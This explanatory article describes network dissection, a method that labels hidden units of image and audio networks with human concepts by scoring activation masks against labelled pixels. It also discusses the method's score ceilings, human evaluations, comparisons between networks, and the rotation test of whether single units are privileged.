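# Network Dissection: Matching Hidden Units to Human Concepts in Vision and Audio Models

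## Hidden units, activations and the search for concept detectors

Network dissection labels the hidden units of a trained neural network with concepts that people can name, such as "tree", "striped" or "dog bark". *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for networks that classify images. The method records how strongly each unit responds to a large set of labelled images, scores how well those responses agree with each label, and gives the unit the label that fits best. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) adapted the approach to networks that process sound.

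Such labels are needed because training a neural network leaves no description of what any unit does. Engineers choose the task, the training data and the number of units, but an automatic procedure sets the connection strengths. AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, has 60 million of these adjustable numbers.

### From input to activations

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The first layer receives the input, which for an image means the colour values of its pixels. The last layer produces the output, for instance one score for every type of scene the network can name. The layers in between are hidden, and a unit is one variable in such a layer. To compute its value, the unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, which in many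 networks replaces negative sums with zero:

$$a = \phi(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of incoming numbers, $w$ the weights, $b$ the constant and $\phi$ the non-linear function. The result, $a$, is the unit's activation. Training changes $w$ and $b$.

What counts as one unit depends on the type of network. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, a unit applies the same small set of weights at many places across the image. This produces a grid of numbers, one for each place, called an activation map. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied an AlexNet-type network whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 units, also called channels, each with a 13 by 13 map. If one of these units responds to trees and the input is a photograph of a park with an oak on the left, the high numbers will be on the left side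 of its map. The network also has fully connected layers near its end, where each of 4,096 units gives a single number for the whole picture.

A transformer, the design behind current language models and many image and audio models, first splits its input into pieces, such as fragments of text or square patches of an image. Each piece occupies one position in a sequence. The units of interest are in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every position separately, so each unit produces one number per position. For an image, a researcher can arrange those numbers in the order of the patches to get something like an activation map, as *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) describes. The map is only approximate because the attention part of each layer has already mixed information between positions, so a high number at the patch with the oak may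 be partly due to the bench beside it.

Many analyses need one number per input rather than one per position. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages over all positions in a text. This average can be low even when a unit responds strongly to a brief event. A unit that outputs 10 at one position out of a hundred and zero at the rest averages 0.1, although its peak is as high as that of a unit that outputs 10 at every position.

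The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect its activation at a given place. In a convolutional network it grows from layer to layer, since each unit takes input from a neighbourhood of the layer below. One can calculate its size from the architecture, but the result is larger than the region the unit responds to in practice. Zhou and colleagues measured the difference by taking the images that activated a unit most, making about 5,000 copies of each with a small patch covered at a different spot, and recording how far the activation changed. In the last stage of convolution and pooling (a step that shrinks the maps), the theoretical field was a square 195 pixels wide, while the measured one averaged 72 pixels, about a seventh of the area.

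### Sound as an image-like input

A sound recording is a sequence of numbers called the waveform. Most audio networks receive it as a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other, in which each cell holds the strength of one band of frequencies at one moment. McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*. Software slices the waveform into overlapping frames of 10 to 30 milliseconds and fades each frame towards its edges. A Fourier transform then gives the strength of each frequency within the frame, and the software arranges the results in time order. Many systems also regroup the frequencies on the mel scale, which approximates human hearing.

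Once sound has this form, networks designed for pictures can process it with few changes. In *AST*, Gong, Chung and Glass (2021) introduced the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, which turns *t* seconds of sound into a grid of 128 frequency bands by 100*t* time steps, then cuts the grid into overlapping patches of 16 by 16 cells. A ten-second clip gives 1,212 patches, so each unit produces 1,212 activations, each tied to about a sixth of a second and a limited range of frequencies.

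Spectrograms differ from pictures in ways that affect what a unit's label can mean. A tree in a photograph is still a tree if it is moved or enlarged. Shifting a pattern along the time axis of a spectrogram also leaves the sound much the same, but McLoughlin and colleagues warn that a large shift along the frequency axis can turn it into a different sound. Enlarging the pattern changes both its duration and its frequency range.

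### Training and ablation

Networks acquire their weights in two main ways. In supervised training, people label every example with the correct answer, such as "kitchen" for a photograph of a kitchen, and the training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's output matches. In self-supervised training, the answer comes from the data itself. Researchers have trained such networks to colour grey photographs, solve picture puzzles or match images to the ambient sound recorded with them. For audio, *SSAST* (2021) hides random patches of a spectrogram and trains the network to pick out the right patch for each gap and to reconstruct it. Neither form of training prescribes what a hidden unit should respond to. Labels in supervised training apply only to the output layer, where each unit stands for one class by design. A hidden unit may come to respond to trees because that response helped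 with the task, or at least did no harm.

Ablation means switching off a unit, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring what changes. In a convolutional layer, this sets the unit's entire activation map to zero. In a transformer, the feed-forward part of a layer adds up a contribution from each unit, which is the unit's activation multiplied by a fixed list of outgoing weights. Setting the activation to zero at every position removes that unit's contribution, which changes the input to later layers. The unit's importance is the size of the resulting change, such as the drop in image classification accuracy.

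### Single cells and scene networks

The search for units with a nameable role began in neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from single brain cells of anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. Many cells responded best to a narrow slit of light, or to an edge between light and dark, at one particular angle. Turning the slit by more than five to ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. One cell did not respond to round spots of any size, and the experimenters found the horizontal slit that made it fire only by trying many shapes. Chance had also helped them at the start, in 1958, when a cell they had been recording from for hours suddenly fired as they slid a black dot into their instrument (recounted in *The life of the cortical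 column*).

Later recordings in people found some individual brain cells that respond to different photographs of one person and also to that person's written or spoken name. Neuroscientists call these concept cells, and the best known fired at pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The recordings come from patients with epilepsy who have electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. Researchers show them pictures to find out which ones make each cell fire. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes a screening session of about a hundred pictures, each shown six times.

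Two difficulties in interpreting these cells also apply to artificial networks. First, a label can be incomplete. The Aniston cell also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Second, a cell can be labelled only with concepts that the experimenters tested. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* notes that any unresponsive cell in its sample might have proved selective if the experimenters had shown the right concept.

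Artificial networks remove many of the practical obstacles, since a researcher can read every activation for as many inputs as the computer can process. Zhou and colleagues used this access to examine a network trained on 2.4 million photographs to classify scenes into 205 types, such as bedroom or art gallery. The training labels did not identify the objects in the photographs. For each unit, the researchers collected the 60 images with the strongest activations and cropped each to the region that activated the unit. Crowd workers then named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple colours to whole scenes. The researchers added three images that did not belong to catch careless answers. They measured a unit's precision as the share of images that fitted the theme and kept only units above 75%, around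 60% of the units in each layer.

Early layers had more units for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects. Of the scene network's 256 units in the last stage of convolution and pooling, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, with each lamp unit responding to a particular type of lamp. A network with the same design, trained to name objects and animals, had 15 units for dogs. The scene network had more object units than this second network, although only the second had received object labels. However, 115 of the scene network's 256 units did not detect objects. The researchers said these units might reflect incomplete training or might represent textures and parts.

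Before 2017, researchers named units by this kind of hand-labelling. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that the method does not extend well to large networks. The audio transformer analysed in *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) has 12 layers of 3,072 units, or 36,864 in all. Playing someone 60 clips of five seconds each for every unit would take 3,072 hours. Free descriptions also make networks hard to compare, because one worker may write "horizontal lines" where another would write "crosswalk". Network dissection replaces the workers' judgement of each unit with a fixed list of concepts, labelled once and used for every network.

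### Three questions behind the word "detector"

Calling the imagined unit a tree detector may mean that its activations match the presence of trees, that it responds to nothing else, or that the network uses it to recognise trees. Each claim needs different evidence, and each can be partly true.

Matching is the easiest to test. Researchers take photographs in which people have outlined the trees and check whether the unit's activations are high inside the outlines and low elsewhere. Network dissection measures this with intersection over union, the overlap of two regions divided by the total area they cover. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector when its score passes a set threshold, so they use the word for matching alone.

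It is harder to establish whether the unit responds only to trees, particularly from its top images. The sixty strongest might all show trees while the next few hundred include radio masts and cracked plaster, in which case "branching lines" would be the better label. The problem is worse for rare concepts. Suppose the unit responds to 90% of photographs with trees and only 5% of those without, and that one photograph in twenty contains trees. In a thousand photographs, it will respond to 45 with trees and about 48 without. Although the unit separates the two groups well, slightly more than half of its responses are to photographs without trees. A unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units.

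Whether a network uses a unit depends on the rest of the network. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) separate this question from what the unit responds to, and propose answering it by ablation, which means turning the unit off. If the network is just as good at naming forests and parks without its tree unit, later layers may give that unit little weight, or other units may carry the same information. If a layer has 15 units for buildings, losing one might barely affect performance. A unit could also be essential even if nobody can find a name for it.

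Two results suggest that the scene network relies on objects, but they are easily mistaken for evidence about individual units. Zhou and colleagues deleted parts of photographs step by step, keeping as little as the network needed to name the scene correctly, and the bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms. They also counted how many units responded to each kind of object. The count correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). Deleting a bed from a photograph changes the input to every unit at once, and a correlation across kinds of object does not test any single unit, so neither result shows that switching off a bed unit would make the network worse at recognising bedrooms.

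## How network dissection scores a unit against a concept

Bau and colleagues treat each unit as if it outlined just one kind of thing in photographs, then measure how well its outlines match the labels for a concept. The procedure runs an already trained network on the photographs without training it further, so it works on any convolutional layer.

### The Broden data

The labels come from Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, which the researchers built from five existing collections. It contains 63,305 images, with labels for six categories of concept.

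| Category | Concepts | Average number of images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | outlined pixels |
| Part | 234 | 854 | outlined pixels |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | outlined pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | pixels of that colour |

Software labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names. The researchers merged synonyms across the five collections, ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in the original data counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The six categories add up to 1,376 concepts, but the paper gives a total of 1,197 and does not explain the difference. Some words may count in more than one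 category.

A unit cannot score well if its concept is missing from this list. In their extended account of the method, Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of something units might detect but Broden does not name. A unit's concept can also be narrower than any label. For example, a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would score low for "chair", and the method might not count it as a detector of anything.

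### From activations to a label

The software first stores each unit's activation map for every image. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, conv5 for short, a map has 13 by 13 positions, which makes about 10.7 million positions per unit over the whole of Broden. For each unit $k$, the software then finds the threshold $T_k$ that the activation $a_k$ exceeds at 0.5% of all positions:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

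A unit "fires" wherever its activation exceeds its threshold. For a conv5 unit, this happens at about 53,500 positions, or less than one per image on average. Because each unit has its own threshold, all units fire equally often, including those that respond to nothing in particular.

An activation map is much coarser than the labels, so the software enlarges it to match their size. It places each value of the map at the centre of the corresponding receptive field and fills the pixels in between by bilinear interpolation, which blends the nearest values. The pixels whose values reach $T_k$ in the enlarged map form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$, for image $x$. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the mask can be a few pixels out of place, because a unit does not always respond to the exact centre of its receptive field.

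The score compares this mask with $L_c(x)$, the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The vertical bars denote pixel counts, so the numerator is the overlap and the denominator is the total area the two regions cover. Both sums run over many images before the division, so large objects affect the score more than small ones. The score falls when the unit fires in an image without the concept or fails to fire where the concept appears.

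Suppose the probe data consist of 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, or ten million pixels in all. A unit that fires at 0.5% of them has a mask of 50,000 pixels. The software might find these overlaps with three concepts:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap with the mask | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 200,000 | 20,000 | 230,000 | 0.087 |
| Saddle | 20,000 | 3,000 | 67,000 | 0.045 |
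| Grass | 800,000 | 30,000 | 820,000 | 0.037 |

For "horse", the union is 50,000 + 200,000 − 20,000 = 230,000 pixels. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept when the IoU is above 0.04, so this unit passes for "horse" and "saddle" but fails for "grass". When a unit passes for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest score, here "horse". Grass scores lower than horse, even though it covers 60% of the mask and horses cover only 40%, because so much of the grass lies outside the mask.

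Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of *unique detectors*. This is the number of different concepts among the labels of the units that pass the cut, so it can be far smaller than the number of detectors. The project's website has a results page for each layer it analysed, with both counts in the title. One MIT CSAIL page is titled *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, and at least 19 of its 166 detectors have the label "grass".

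The 2017 procedure uses the same images to pick a unit's label and to score that label. The label is the concept with the highest of more than a thousand scores, so its score is probably somewhat inflated by luck, particularly for concepts with only a few dozen images. *Net2Vec* (2018), which adapts the method to search for the best unit for each concept, avoids this by choosing the unit on one set of images and reporting its score on another.

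### A ceiling on the score

An IoU of 1 would mean that the mask and the labelled region coincide exactly. Most concepts cannot come near that value, because the threshold fixes the size of the mask regardless of how common the concept is. Let $m$ be the share of pixels in the mask and $p$ the share that carries the label. The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

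$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m, p)}{\max(m, p)}$$

With $m = 0.005$ and a concept that covers 5% of pixels, the maximum IoU is 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1, which a unit reaches only if its entire mask lies on the concept. For a concept that covers 20%, the maximum is 0.025, so even a unit that fires only on that concept fails the 0.04 threshold. The threshold rules out any concept that covers more than 12.5% of pixels. It also rules out concepts that cover less than 0.02%, because the mask is then more than 25 times as large as the labelled region.

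If a unit fires at random places, the overlap is $mp$ and the union is $m + p - mp$. At 5% coverage, this gives a chance score of 0.00025 / 0.05475, or about 0.005. The chance score never exceeds $m$, so the cut is at least eight times a random unit's expected score.

| Share of pixels with the concept | Chance score | Ceiling | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
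| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.0046 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.0048 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.0049 | 0.025 | impossible |

The same cutoff is therefore lenient for rare concepts and strict for common ones. If a concept covers 1% of pixels, a unit can count as a detector for it even when 88% of the unit's mask lies outside the concept. The cutoff is strict for colours because eleven of them share all the pixels, so an average colour covers 9% and a unit can score at most 0.055 against it.

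The sums for a concept include only the Broden images with at least one label from the same category, so these shares do not always refer to the whole dataset. Some images have no texture labels, for example, and counting them would penalise a unit for firing on stripes that nobody had labelled. Restricting the images can change both $m$ and $p$. An average texture accounts for about 2% of the labelled texture images but only 0.2% of all images. A unit that responds to stripes may fire at 3% of positions in the texture images but only 0.5% overall, which raises its ceiling for a texture with 2% coverage from 0.25 to 0.67. Network dissection chooses a unit's top label by comparing scores across categories, even though their ceilings differ.

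The ceiling on IoU weakens one criticism of the method. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the best examples in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 30%, and that the 0.04 cutoff is "surprisingly low" and unexplained. The highest score is 0.293, for a unit that matches trains. If trains cover 1.7% of the relevant pixels and the unit fires at 0.5% of them, the maximum possible IoU is about 0.29. The low scores are partly due to the activation threshold, so they alone do not show that the match is poor.

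The objection to the cutoff is stronger. Bau and colleagues defend it by noting that other values change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. This supports comparisons between networks, but it does not show that a particular unit with a score of 0.05 deserves its label. Results from the start of training suggest caution about such labels. After only nine training steps, 55 units in the third convolutional layer of an AlexNet already passed, and two of them reached 0.09 for "sky" (MIT CSAIL, *55/384 units covering 10 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*). A simple response to smooth, bright areas could produce such a score, since sky often looks like that. By about 300,000 steps, the same layer had 101 detectors for 38 concepts (MIT CSAIL, *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*).

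Zhou and colleagues also tested the other threshold, the share of positions at which a unit fires, with values from 0.25% to 4%. Below 0.5%, the method identified fewer objects. Above it, more units received general labels such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but the best label for both became "brown" at a looser threshold. The researchers conclude that a tight threshold reveals what a unit responds to most specifically. The ceiling on scores is another possible explanation, because a colour that covers a tenth of all pixels can score at most 0.05 when the threshold is 0.5%, but up to 0.4 when it is 4%. A label therefore describes a unit's strongest responses and may change if weaker ones are counted.

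*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared 18 measures of agreement, and IoU was among the five that passed two basic tests of reliability.

### Labels from a segmentation model

Researchers who wanted to use photographs outside Broden's fixed set had to label them first. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) replaced the human labels with those of a segmentation model, a separate network trained to mark which pixels belong to which concept. They applied it to photographs that the tested network had not seen in training. The formula for the score is the same, but each unit now fires at 1% of positions instead of 0.5%. The cutoff remains 0.04, which also appears in the project's code, *dissect_all.sh*.

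The new list has 1,825 concepts, covering objects, parts, materials and colours but no scenes or textures. Its length is somewhat misleading, because 1,340 of the 1,452 parts are artificial. To find units that specialise in one side of an object, the researchers added four parts for each of the 335 object classes: the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around the object.

Doubling the share of positions doubles the highest score a common concept can reach. A concept that covers 5% of pixels can now score up to 0.2, and one that covers 20% can score up to 0.05, which is enough to pass. The highest possible chance score also rises to 0.01, so the cutoff is now only four times that score. The 2017 and 2020 counts are not comparable, because the images and concepts changed as well.

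The segmentation model makes many mistakes. Its mean IoU against human labels is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. If it marks only half of the pixels that show trees, a unit that fires on exactly the tree pixels will score 0.5 instead of 1. Errors can also raise a score, for example when the segmentation model labels hedges as trees and the unit fires on hedges too. The mean weights rare and common classes equally, so the labels for common objects may be better than 23.4% suggests.

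Bau and colleagues used this version on a VGG-16 network that had been trained to classify scenes into 365 types. The 512 units in the last of its 13 convolutional layers matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched more parts (25) but fewer objects (28).

Unit 150, a detector in the last layer, is labeled "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. The training labels included airfields, hangars and runways, but no airplanes. To check the unit's label, the researchers tested it on ImageNet, a separate collection of images in 1,000 object classes, including airliners and warplanes. They classified an image as an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This rule reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else) of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

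A unit with an IoU of 9% can therefore separate airplanes from other objects quite well. IoU falls when the unit misses a wing or spills over into the sky, while the ImageNet test needs only one high value anywhere in the image. Airplanes are also rare in photographs of scenes. If they covered 0.1% of the pixels, a unit that fires at 1% of them could have an IoU of at most 10%.

However, balanced accuracy can make a unit look more specific than it is when the concept is rare, as with the imagined tree unit. When only two images in a thousand show an airplane, most of the images that exceed unit 150's threshold could well show something else. The same problem occurs in GoogLeNet, another scene network, where a unit also labeled "airplane" has a higher IoU of 0.144. Bau and colleagues observed in 2017 that this unit responds to "white ellipsoids and jets".

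Researchers can also use a segmentation model to label the units of image generators, whose pictures come without human labels. Bau and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained to produce pictures of kitchens. The greatest variety of objects and parts appeared in the fifth of its 15 convolutional layers, whereas in the classifier it appeared near the end. The fifth layer had 19 units for objects and 41 for parts. The activity of unit 314, labelled as part of a window, predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Some pictures contained large windows even though the unit had not fired, so other units can presumably produce them too.

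### How people judged the labels

In 2017 the researchers also asked people whether the automatic labels were right. For this test, they reused phrases that crowd workers had written in 2014, three for each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They took the most common phrase for each unit or, when all three differed, the one whose writer was most confident. They kept only the units whose phrase other raters judged valid.

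For each remaining unit, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating regions highlighted and voted on whether a given phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from people and others from network dissection, and raters saw them in random order without being told which were which.

| Layer | Units in the test | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network dissection labels judged descriptive |
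|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues call the conv5 labels comparable to human descriptions, which is generous given the gap of 20 percentage points. The 71% figure also leaves out the 62 conv5 units for which people had found no valid phrase. If these count as failures, network dissection described about 54% of the layer. Raters also saw only the top 15 images, so the test could not show what else a unit responds to.

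The quality of the automatic labels depended on the type of concept. Among the conv5 units, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for objects, compared with 90% of the human phrases. For textures, they accepted 39% of the automatic labels and 96% of the human phrases. Scenes were the only category where the automatic labels did better, at 86% compared with 81%, but there were only 21 scene units.

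Some mismatches at conv1 show that a label can fit the data and still be misleading. Network dissection chose the texture "veined" where people wrote "green". In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, it chose "sky" for a unit that people called "blue". Units in this layer take input from a patch of the image too small to distinguish sky from a blue wall, but much of the blue in Broden is presumably sky. Bau and colleagues attribute the weak results at conv1 to Broden's limited range of colours and textures.

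### Comparisons between networks

Because the procedure is automatic, the researchers could apply it to dozens of networks. All were convolutional image networks from 2017 or earlier, so the patterns they found may not hold for transformers or today's much larger models.

The automatic labels for AlexNet shifted from colours and textures in the first two layers to more objects and parts at conv5, a trend already found by hand. Zhou and colleagues found that objects and scenes also became more common in the later layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

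They ranked the architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and the researchers suggest that deeper networks are easier to interpret. Networks trained on scenes generally had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene involves several kinds of object. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give the numbers for objects in two of the architectures:

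| Network | Training images | Units in the layer | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | scenes | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | scenes | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

These counts contradict the claim in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the threshold, since around 40% pass for objects alone. The ranking of networks also depends on the measure. ResNet trained on scenes matches about twice as many objects as AlexNet but has eight times as many units, so it matches far fewer different objects per unit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors might favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first. The networks also differ in width and design, so the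 evidence that depth itself helps is weak.

The training task had a large effect on which concepts the units detected. Self-supervised AlexNet networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors, and Bau and colleagues report that none came close to the networks trained on ImageNet or on scenes. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the conv5 result for a scene network after long training. MIT CSAIL's *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the corresponding result for a network trained to match images to sound, including units for cars, heads and hair and many for banded textures. A network trained to colour photographs saw only grey images and had almost no colour detectors.

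Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that units come to represent concepts the task requires. The results fit that idea but do not establish it, because a network that receives no colour input cannot respond to colour, whether or not colour would be useful. Zhou and colleagues also found many object detectors in a smaller ResNet trained to caption photographs. Object detectors can therefore emerge without human labels for individual objects, although captions do mention objects by name.

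Zhou and colleagues also tracked units during training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each. Some units changed labels, including two that first matched roads and later matched cars and airplanes. When the researchers retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 conv5 units kept their concept. Most of the other 117 switched to a concept that looked similar, with 47 keeping the type of shape, 31 the texture and 18 the colour. For example, a unit for white dogs became one for waterfalls. These changes suggest that a unit may respond to a visual pattern, such as a pale, rough patch, that fits different concepts in different sets of images.

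Four versions of the scene network that differed only in their random starting weights had similar numbers of detectors. Removing dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training, led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 50.0% to 49.2%.

To study width, Bau and colleagues tripled the number of conv5 units in AlexNet from 256 to 768. They also replaced the fully connected layers with an average over each activation map, so width was not the only change. The new network had many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy. Increasing the number of units further, to 1,024 or 2,048, added few new concepts. They suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or that additional concepts may not help to classify scenes.

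Networks with more unique object detectors also tended to do better when the researchers reused their activations to recognise 40 kinds of human action. But the supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters, so much of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two kinds of training. The most accurate network, ResNet trained on ImageNet, had fewer object detectors than ResNet trained on scenes. Adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy slightly to 50.5% but sharply reduced its number of detectors.

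## Whether a single unit is the right thing to label

Network dissection searches for concepts in one unit at a time. That makes sense only if a concept is more likely to appear in a single unit than in an arbitrary mixture of units, and researchers disagreed about whether this was true before the method existed.

### Axes and directions

At each position in an image, AlexNet's conv5 layer outputs 256 numbers, one per unit. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space called activation space, where each unit is one axis. Other directions in this space are just as easy to measure, by multiplying each unit's activation by a fixed weight and adding the results.

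$$a_v = v_1 a_1 + v_2 a_2 + \dots + v_{256}\, a_{256}$$

A single unit is the special case of a weighted sum of units in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The next layer also computes weighted sums, so it can use a combination of several units as easily as one unit. The arithmetic therefore does not guarantee the assumption behind network dissection, that single units match concepts in a way that other combinations generally do not.

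In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that produced the highest values for single units and for random directions. The images in each set seemed to share a theme, whether the set came from a unit or a random direction. Bau and colleagues quote their conclusion that there is "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations". On this view, the layer as a whole carries the meaning, and labelling one unit reveals little about how the network organises its information.

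The evidence came from looking at a few top images. Images with extreme values along the same direction may lie close together in activation space, and trained networks tend to place similar images near each other. The top images along almost any direction could therefore share a theme, even if the direction matches no concept well when weaker responses are included.

### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues tested the claim with their own score. They took the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation, with every rotation of the 256-dimensional space equally likely. A rotation turns all the axes together and keeps them at right angles. This produced 256 new units, each a weighted sum of the old ones, which they dissected as if the new units belonged to the network.

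The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors (distinct concepts matched by at least one unit) than the original. If concepts lay along most directions, the rotated layer would have matched different concepts, but roughly as many of them.

The rotation does not harm classification. For example, suppose a layer has only two units, one that responds to trees and one that responds to cars. A 45-degree rotation gives the new units $r_1 = (a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $r_2 = (a_2 - a_1)/\sqrt{2}$.

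| Photograph | Tree unit, $a_1$ | Car unit, $a_2$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | −2.83 |
| Car | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Tree and car | 4 | 4 | 5.66 | 0 |

The unit $r_1$ has the same value for a tree as for a car, so neither label fits it. A later layer can still recover the tree unit's activation by multiplying $r_1$ by 0.71 and $r_2$ by −0.71 and adding the results. The sum is 4 for the photographs with a tree and 0 for the one without.

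The same holds for any rotation $Q$. If $f(x)$ is the layer's output for image $x$ and $g$ is the rest of the network, one can build a new version of the rest, $g'$, that first undoes the rotation:

$$g'(r) = g(Q^{\top} r), \qquad g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{\top}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))$$

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every image. Bau and colleagues conclude that a network can classify well whether or not its units match concepts, so researchers have to measure the match separately from accuracy.

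A rotation mixes the units of a real layer more thoroughly than a two-dimensional example suggests. The squares of the 256 weights in each new unit add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16, or 0.06, and even the largest is usually about 0.2. A rotated unit therefore normally has a high value only when several original units are active together, and those units may respond to quite different things. The researchers also rotated the layer in small steps, from no change to the full rotation, and the number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew.

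The network's axes might be special because its non-linear function acts on each unit separately. In the example above, a function that replaces negative values with zero would leave the tree photograph's original activations, 4 and 0, unchanged, but it would change the rotated values from 2.83 and −2.83 to 2.83 and 0. Rotating these back would give 2 and 2 instead of 4 and 0, as if the photograph showed a faint tree and a faint car. Training therefore cannot freely rotate the axes without changing what the layer computes. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this term to the units of language models.

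The test is good evidence against the claim that all directions match concepts equally well, at least for this layer of this network. It doesn't establish that the axes are the best directions available. Suppose the network represented "tree" by an equal mixture of three units. Each unit would match trees only moderately well, but the axes would still score higher than a random rotation, which has practically no chance of producing a direction close to that mixture. The result also doesn't show that each detector has a separate function in the network, since the score depends only on when units fire.

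Bau and colleagues use the rotation result to explain why adding batch normalization to AlexNet sharply reduced its number of detectors. Their intuition is that batch normalization evens out differences in scale between units, which lets the axes rotate easily during training and has an effect like the random rotation. They did not test this explanation. ResNet-152 uses batch normalization throughout, yet it had more unique detectors than any other architecture in the 2017 comparison, so batch normalization does not prevent units from matching concepts. It may still reduce the number of matches, because ResNet-152 is much deeper and wider than AlexNet and might have had even more unique detectors without it.

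### Concepts spread over several units

To look for directions that match concepts better than the axes do, one has to search for them. Fong and Vedaldi did so in *Net2Vec* (2018). For each concept, they trained a set of weights, one per unit, to combine the units' masks into a single prediction of where the concept appears:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_{k,c}\, M_k(x)\right)$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit $k$, as in network dissection, $w_{k,c}$ is the weight of that unit for concept $c$, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Fong and Vedaldi then compared the combined mask with the labels in the same way as a single unit's mask. For most concepts, several units together matched the labels better than the best single unit, and many units contributed to more than one concept.

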